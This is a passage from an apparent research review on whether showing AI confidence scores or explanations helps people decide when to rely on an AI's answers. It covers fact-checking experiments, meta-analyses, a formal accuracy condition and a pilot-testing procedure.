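No group saw a score without an explanation, so the explanations may have been unnecessary. A follow-up study gives some reason for caution about the gains. Participants judged each answer three times: first alone, then with the explanation, then with a score as well. Adding the visual fidelity score moved accuracy from 63.4% to 63.5%, and adding the contrastiveness score moved it from 60.7% to 61.2%. The share of people who were unsure fell from 19.0% to 5.0% in the visual fidelity group and from 17.7% to 6.3% in the contrastiveness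 group. The scores therefore led more people to commit to a judgement, but accuracy stayed about the same. The follow-up did not test the product score, which did best in the main study.

The scores came from checks by GPT-4o, which answered 91% of the same 500 questions correctly, compared with 70% for LLaVA. A developer with access to GPT-4o could therefore have asked it the original question. He and colleagues found that two smaller models also worked as checkers, but this only partly answers the objection, because one of them also answered the questions much better than LLaVA.

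### Reasons for being unsure in fact-checking

The most direct test of explained uncertainty is the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence*, which is also chapter 7 of Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). Of the four studies, only this one had a group that saw a numeric score with no explanation. In the version posted in January 2026, 208 people each judged eight claims. For every claim, they saw an LLM's verdict (true or false), a certainty percentage, and two evidence documents they could click to open. About 70 people also saw an explanation of the verdict, about 70 saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and the rest saw a sentence that only restated the verdict and the percentage.

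The uncertainty explanations came from CLUE, a method the same researchers had introduced in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025). CLUE finds passages where the claim and the evidence agree or conflict, then has the model describe how each one affected its certainty. In that paper, people rated CLUE's explanations as more helpful and informative than those from ordinary prompting.

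One claim in the experiment was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as went into building it. The model judged this false, with 31% certainty. The evidence included a headline saying that a professor did *not* say this. The uncertainty explanation listed the headline as a contradiction of the claim that raised the model's certainty, but listed the words "will 'never generate' the energy invested", from the same headline, as agreement that lowered it. This may accurately describe how the model got confused, but it presents a plain denial to the reader as mixed evidence. The explanation of the verdict was more useful because it cited the original quotation, which was that a windmill on a good site could generate the energy used to build it in three years or less. One participant in the uncertainty group described some of the explanations as "very contradictory".

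The researchers first planned to ask people whether each claim was true. In trial sessions, people ignored the AI and read the evidence, so the researchers instead had participants choose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research, and added a five-minute limit. The results therefore measure actual reliance on the AI. Accuracy is the share of decisions in which a person used a right prediction or declined a wrong one. Half of the predictions were right.

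| | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | Score, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right predictions used | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Wrong predictions used | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Correct decisions (calculated) | 69.6% | 68.3% | 68.7% |
| Predictions used at high certainty | 57.9% | 65.6% | 64.5% |
| Predictions used at low certainty | 45.7% | 50.0% | 43.8% |
| People who opened every evidence document | 55% | 57% | 83% |

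Reliance (p = .164), participants' confidence in their decisions, and their trust in the system did not differ significantly between the groups. The groups' calculated accuracies were within 1.3 points of each other. People who saw the uncertainty explanations used the fewest wrong predictions but also the fewest right ones. Each person judged only four wrong predictions, so the share of wrong predictions used could differ by about eight points between groups by chance alone. The study rules out a large benefit from explaining the uncertainty, but not a modest one.

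When people could also read the evidence, a score without an explanation thus did as well as either kind of explanation. All but three of the 208 participants opened at least one document, and those who had no explanation were much more likely to open all of them. The explanations seem to have replaced some of the reading without making decisions better or worse. Some participants would count that as a gain, and they rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than the bare restatement. The experiment did not test whether explaining uncertainty would help more when people have no evidence to read.

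The design also limited how much any explanation of uncertainty could help. The researchers chose the claims so that the model was right half the time at both high and low certainty. The certainty score therefore held no information about whether a prediction was right, much like the random percentages that Bussone and colleagues showed their clinicians. People still used 62.6% of the high-certainty predictions and 46.5% of the low-certainty ones, which gained them nothing. An explanation that made them give more weight to the model's uncertainty would not have helped either.

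## Task features that decide the comparison

The single comparisons point in different directions, so several research groups have pooled experiments like these to look for an average effect.

### The pooled evidence

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, so that results on different scales could be compared. People with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23).

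They then sorted the effect sizes by what the interface showed:

| Interface | Effect sizes | Team against the better of person and AI | Team against the person alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | 101 | −0.12 (−0.31 to 0.07) | 0.59 |
| No confidence score | 269 | −0.29 (−0.50 to −0.08) | 0.66 |
| Explanation | 142 | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) | 0.62 |
| No explanation | 228 | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) | 0.65 |

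Neither confidence scores nor explanations made a significant difference on either measure. Vaccaro and colleagues concluded that researchers might focus less on them and more on the type of task, the relative ability of person and AI, and how the two divide the work.

The table is weak evidence about the displays themselves because its rows contain different experiments. Bansal and colleagues showed a score to everyone who worked with the AI, and they chose an AI about as accurate as its users. That choice partly explains why their results raise the average for interfaces with scores.

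In *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) compared groups within the same experiments. They kept nine of 393 articles, all reporting classification experiments that showed each display to a separate group. Across 11 comparisons with 999 observations, showing an explanation with the prediction raised accuracy by 0.07 standard deviations over showing the prediction alone, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.30.

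That figure can't show which of the two displays works better either. Schemmer and colleagues counted confidence scores as a kind of explanation, so the average grouped the score arm of the income experiment with the SHAP bars. They could not include the 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, the most precise test of adding explanations to a score, because it had no arm with only the prediction.

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 27 articles. In a comparison with 7,706 participants, explanations added little to task performance beyond AI predictions alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains. The type of explanation (feature contributions, similar cases or counterfactuals) made no significant difference.

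*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a meta-analysis in which AI agents search for papers, extract the results and repeat the analysis as new studies appear. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, all on generative AI. People working with AI showed larger gains over people working alone when the interface included explanations (p = .002). This is the most favourable pooled result for explanations, but it is exploratory, compares different experiments with each other, and was not corrected for multiple comparisons. Explanations that only led people to accept more answers from a strong model would produce the same result. The average team still did worse than the better of person and AI (g = −0.35), and the paper reports no pooled result for confidence scores.

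### What the averages hide

The average effect is near zero probably because the displays help on some tasks and do harm on others, rather than because they have no effect anywhere. Schemmer and colleagues calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new study would probably fall, of −0.59 to 0.74. If people's accuracy on a task has a standard deviation of ten points, that range runs from a loss of about six points to a gain of about seven. The average is therefore little help to a designer working on one task.

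Whether people find out when the AI was wrong may be one feature that separates the gains from the losses. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and recorded which experiments told participants the right answer after each case. Only ten papers included conditions with this feedback. With explanations and feedback, teams tended to beat the better of person and AI (g = 0.30, from −0.18 to 0.48). With explanations but no feedback, they did clearly worse (g = −0.31, from −0.48 to −0.11). Without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference.

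The researchers suggest that feedback lets people learn when an explanation goes with a reliable answer. This is plausible, but the evidence is limited. The result for explanations with feedback is based on 24 effect sizes, and none of the experiments varied feedback while holding the rest constant. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every item and included 11 arms with explanations, so their study may supply a large part of the 24. Their teams with explanations did better than either the person or the AI alone, but so did the teams that had feedback and only a confidence score.

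### The d and f condition

A two-choice task allows an exact statement of what a display has to do. Let the AI be right with probability $a$. Users reject a share $d$ of its wrong answers and a share $f$ of its right ones, so $d$ is 100% minus overreliance, and $f$ is underreliance. The accuracy of the final decisions is then

$$a(1 - f) + (1 - a)d.$$

Subtracting $a$ gives the gain over the AI alone, $(1-a)d - af$. People beat the AI when

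$$(1-a)\,d > a\,f, \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{d}{f} > \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

With $a = 0.75$, $d$ must exceed $3f$, because the AI gives three right answers for every wrong one and each needless rejection cancels one useful one. The condition becomes harder quickly as the AI improves:

| AI accuracy | $d$ must exceed | Right answers a user can reject, having rejected half of the wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
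| 50% | $f$ | 50% |
| 60% | 1.5$f$ | 33% |
| 75% | 3$f$ | 17% |
| 84% | 5.25$f$ | 10% |
| 90% | 9$f$ | 6% |
| 95% | 19$f$ | 3% |

When two displays are tested on the same cases, the one with the larger $(1-a)d - af$ gives higher accuracy, even if the other causes less overreliance. If an explanation raises acceptance of the AI's right and wrong answers alike by $k$ points, both $d$ and $f$ fall by $k$, and accuracy changes by $(2a-1)k$. Ten points of extra acceptance add five points of accuracy when the AI is right 75% of the time and nothing when it is right half the time.

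With more than two options, the condition still holds if $d$ is error recovery, the share of the AI's errors that users replace with the right answer.

### Error overlap

Whether a user can reach the necessary $d$ depends on which cases they find hard. Take 100 two-choice cases on which the AI is right 75 times. It is right on 51 of the 60 cases where its confidence is high and on 24 of the 40 where its confidence is low. Users who see the score accept the high-confidence answers and decide the rest themselves. Two people, each right on 70 of the 100 cases when working alone, get very different results:

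| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right alone on the 60 high-confidence cases | 48 | 40 |
| Right alone on the 40 low-confidence cases | 22 (55%) | 30 (75%) |
| Right alone on all 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Right with the score | 51 + 22 = 73 | 51 + 30 = 81 |

With the same confidence score, Ana gets two fewer cases right than the AI alone, and Ben gets six more. Ana finds the same cases hard as the AI does, so her judgment is no better than the AI's when its confidence is low. A person who takes over the low-confidence cases improves on the AI only by getting more than 60% of them right, because that is the AI's accuracy on those cases. Zhang and colleagues' participants were probably like Ana when they judged income profiles, while the people who judged beer reviews were closer to Ben.

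Overlap between Ana's errors and the AI's also limits what other displays can achieve. If she is right only on cases where the AI is also right, she can't use what she already knows to correct it, however well the display shows her when to doubt it. If her errors are independent of the AI's within each confidence band, at least one of them is right on 91 cases. A confidence score can't get her to 91, because it doesn't distinguish among the 40 low-confidence cases. An explanation could get her closer by showing which of the 40 the AI got wrong. Evidence that supplies a missing fact can take her past 91, because it can correct an error that she and the AI share.

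Vaccaro and colleagues describe two experiments in which people's errors overlapped little with the AI's. In one, by Cabrera and colleagues, people classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. People must therefore have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per hundred pictures. In the other, by Hemmer and colleagues, a model estimated whether it or the person was more likely to be right about each image, kept the images where its own chance was higher and sent the rest to the person. Together they were right 84% of the time, against 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. Users did not have to interpret a score, because the system allocated the images.

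Cohen and colleagues tried a simpler version of this allocation on their visual puzzles. Among the 20 people who had seen the model's probabilities, they replaced a person's answer with the AI's whenever the AI's first choice led its second by more than ten percentage points. Accuracy rose from 60.5% to 69.5%. The participants had the same probabilities on the screen, but they sometimes overruled the AI when its lead was that large. The researchers calculated the gain from old answers to ten puzzles they had picked for their difficulty, so a new group might not reproduce it.

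### The accuracy gap

The strongest pattern in the 2024 meta-analysis was that human-AI teams beat both people and the AI alone when people were more accurate than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (g = −0.54). Cabrera and colleagues ran the same design on hotel reviews, with an AI that was again right 73% of the time. People were right on 55% of the reviews alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone.

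Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Part of the pattern would appear even without that skill. People who are more accurate than the AI are right in most disagreements, so they lose little accuracy by being cautious about its advice, while less accurate people are wrong in most disagreements.

The gap in accuracy between the AI and its users matters when choosing between a score and an explanation. When the AI is much better, an explanation may beat a score simply because it supports every answer, while the score gives people reason to doubt some of them. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, the AI's accuracy was the strongest predictor of the users' accuracy. Users had some ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and explanations did not significantly change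 that ability. In *AutoAnalysis*, gains over unaided people were larger when the AI was the stronger partner (p = .007).

When the person and the AI are about equally accurate, the display has to help the person tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. A confidence score that varies with the AI's accuracy does this without extra effort from the user, but explanations do it only if they are visibly worse for wrong answers.

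### The effort of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) seems to contradict many of the experiments on feature explanations. The time it takes to check an AI's answer may explain the disagreement. Checking is worth a user's time only if the answer may be wrong and the check can show it.

Suppose a correct decision earns five cents, as it did in the review experiments, and a user values their time at $12 an hour, or a third of a cent per second. An answer with 95% confidence has a 5% chance of being wrong, so a perfect check is worth a quarter of a cent, or less than a second of the user's time. At 60% confidence, it is worth two cents, or six seconds. A user might read one relevant sentence in six seconds, but could not work through an argument about a law-school question. People who skip such an argument and accept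 the answer may be behaving sensibly, given what the experiment pays them.

This suggests a use for both displays together, with the score showing where to check and the evidence doing the checking. Take the same 100 cases, and suppose that reading the evidence leads users to reject half of the AI's wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones:

| Cases checked | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Final accuracy |
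|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 75% |
| All 100 | 12.5 | 7.5 | 80% |
| The 40 low-confidence cases | 8 | 2.4 | 80.6% |

Checking fewer than half of the cases gives a slightly better result than checking all of them. Here $d$ is five times $f$, which is well above the break-even ratio for low-confidence cases (24/16, or 1.5) but below the ratio for high-confidence cases (51/9, or about 5.7), so checking the high-confidence cases does more harm than good. The calculation assumes that the evidence works equally well at both levels. In practice, a confident error may come with more convincing evidence, which would be a further reason not to check high-confidence answers but would also mean that nobody catches those errors.

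Fok and Weld treat verifiability as the decisive property. In this account, evidence that is easy to check raises $d$ without raising $f$, and it also shortens each check. A display with only one of these effects may still fail, as the long spoken passages did.

### How well the score matches the AI's accuracy

The case for showing a confidence score depends on the score's quality, and Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested the effect of bad scores in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026). Their 184 participants solved 20 logic puzzles with five options each. They answered each puzzle alone, saw a simulated AI's answer labelled as highly, moderately or slightly confident, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right on ten of the puzzles, while people in a pilot had been right on about 26%.

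Accuracy rose by 20 points between the first answer and the last on puzzles where the confidence label matched the outcome, and by two points where it didn't. Participants who started with a wrong answer mostly adopted the AI's right answer when it came with high confidence and mostly kept their own when it came with low confidence. High confidence also led more people to give up a right answer for a wrong one.

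These figures show how strongly people follow a confidence label. They don't compare a calibrated system with an uncalibrated one, although the paper's terms suggest they do. Fregosi and colleagues called a case calibrated if the AI was right and highly confident or wrong and slightly confident, and miscalibrated if the reverse was true. A system that is calibrated in the usual sense produces both kinds, because a fifth of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are wrong, and those would count as miscalibrated here. Every participant saw eight calibrated and seven miscalibrated cases from the same AI, in a fixed order, and the two sets contained different puzzles. The average gain over all 15 cases was about 12 points.

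It seems that 20 points is close to the most a label could have achieved on these puzzles, and that a real score would achieve part of that, depending on how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. The participants could do little to protect themselves from the bad labels. On a usefulness scale from 1 to 4, they rated high-confidence advice 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87. Their ratings differed much less by whether the label matched the outcome (2.09 against 2.21).

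Vodrahalli and colleagues, cited by Fregosi and colleagues, found that an AI that appears more confident than it should be can sometimes improve people's accuracy, which is an argument for deliberately distorting scores. This follows from the condition on $d$ and $f$. If users reject too many answers from an accurate AI, inflated scores reduce $f$ by more than is lost through $d$. The gain disappears if the AI's accuracy falls or if users learn that the scores are exaggerated. Inflating the scores also removes the only information they gave about which answers to doubt.

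### The type of task

Cohen and colleagues compared several displays on two kinds of problem, with 20 students per group and an AI that was right on six out of ten questions each time. At that accuracy, people beat the AI if their error recovery exceeds 1.5 times the share of right answers they reject. The required recovery in this table comes from that rule:

| Task and display | Right answers rejected | Recovery required | Actual recovery | Accuracy |
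|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles, LLM's reasons | 15.8% | 23.7% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles, probabilities | 24.2% | 36.3% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT, prediction only | 37.5% | 56.3% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT, probabilities | 45.0% | 67.5% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| LSAT, expert's explanation | 31.7% | 47.6% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT, LLM's reasons | 10.8% | 16.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

On the visual puzzles, the displays did not differ significantly, though the group that saw probabilities did slightly better than the others and scored half a point above the AI. On the LSAT questions, people who read the LLM's reasons did far better than every other group. They rejected fewer right answers and corrected more wrong ones, and persuasion alone could not produce both effects. Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic for accuracy and recovery on these questions, so one of the two is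 probably a copying error. But the 17-point gap between the top two groups is much larger than chance would usually produce with 20 people in each.

The researchers' explanation is that words suit verbal problems, while a reader has to translate them back into shapes to use them on a visual puzzle. Haag relies on a similar idea, cognitive fit theory, which holds that people do better when the form of the information matches the task. This could explain why Haag found no overall difference between types of explanation, since a type that suits one task may be wrong for another and the differences would cancel out.

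Other differences between the two tasks could equally have produced the result. The probabilities for the visual puzzles came from a model's output scores and were often spread over several options. For the LSAT questions, ChatGPT-5 gave the probabilities itself when asked how confident it was, and they were often very high for wrong answers. Nobody calibrated either set. The score arm on the LSAT questions therefore tested a poor score. Its last place is a reason to be wary of asking a chatbot for its confidence, but it doesn't show that scores fail on verbal tasks, because Bansal and colleagues' participants did well with a score on the same kind of questions.

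The prompt also asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two on every answer choice, so its written reasons could help people compare the options. This can't fully explain the result, since Bansal and colleagues had also shown arguments for two competing answers, without success. The students earned ten shekels for each right answer, which gave them much more reason to read carefully than a few cents would have, but they earned the same on the visual puzzles, where explanations did not help.

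### Predicting which display will win

A pilot can estimate most of these quantities before the full experiment. It needs cases with known answers, a small group of the intended users and the AI as it will run in practice.

1. Run the AI on several hundred cases and sort them by its confidence. This needs no participants, so there is little reason to economise. With 40 cases in a band and an observed accuracy of 60%, the true figure could be 15 points higher or lower. With 370 cases, the margin is five points.
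2. Have users answer a sample from every band alone. Record how often they are right when the AI is wrong. If this hardly ever happens, a score or a feature explanation has almost nothing to work with, and only evidence containing facts that users lack is worth testing.
3. Predict the score arm. In each band, take the higher of the users' accuracy and the AI's, and average over the bands. Ana's bands give 75%, which is the AI's own accuracy, and Ben's give 81%. Real users will do worse, because they don't know exactly where their own accuracy overtakes the AI's.
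4. Predict the explanation arm. Show another group the AI's answers with explanations, keeping the share of wrong answers that users will meet in practice, and measure $d$, $f$ and the time per case. Do the same with the bare predictions. If the explanation lowers both $d$ and $f$, it is persuading people, and it will raise accuracy only while the AI is right more than half the time.
5. Predict the combined arm by applying the $d$ and $f$ from the explanation group only in the bands where $d/f$ exceeds the AI's ratio of right to wrong answers. If no band passes, the explanation adds nothing to the score. If every band passes, the score saves little checking.

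Step 3 fits the results on the income profiles, where a confidence score did not detectably raise accuracy, and on the beer reviews, where people with a score beat the AI. This fit is weak evidence for the procedure, because its rules come partly from the same results. The procedure also doesn't account for learning, so a pilot of 20 cases may underestimate the benefit of an explanation that people need a hundred cases with feedback to understand.

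The experiment's size then depends on the difference predicted from the pilot. If the standard deviation of users' accuracy is 12 points, the experiment needs about 250 people in each of two arms to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference. If it is six points, as it was on the beer reviews, about 63 per arm are enough.
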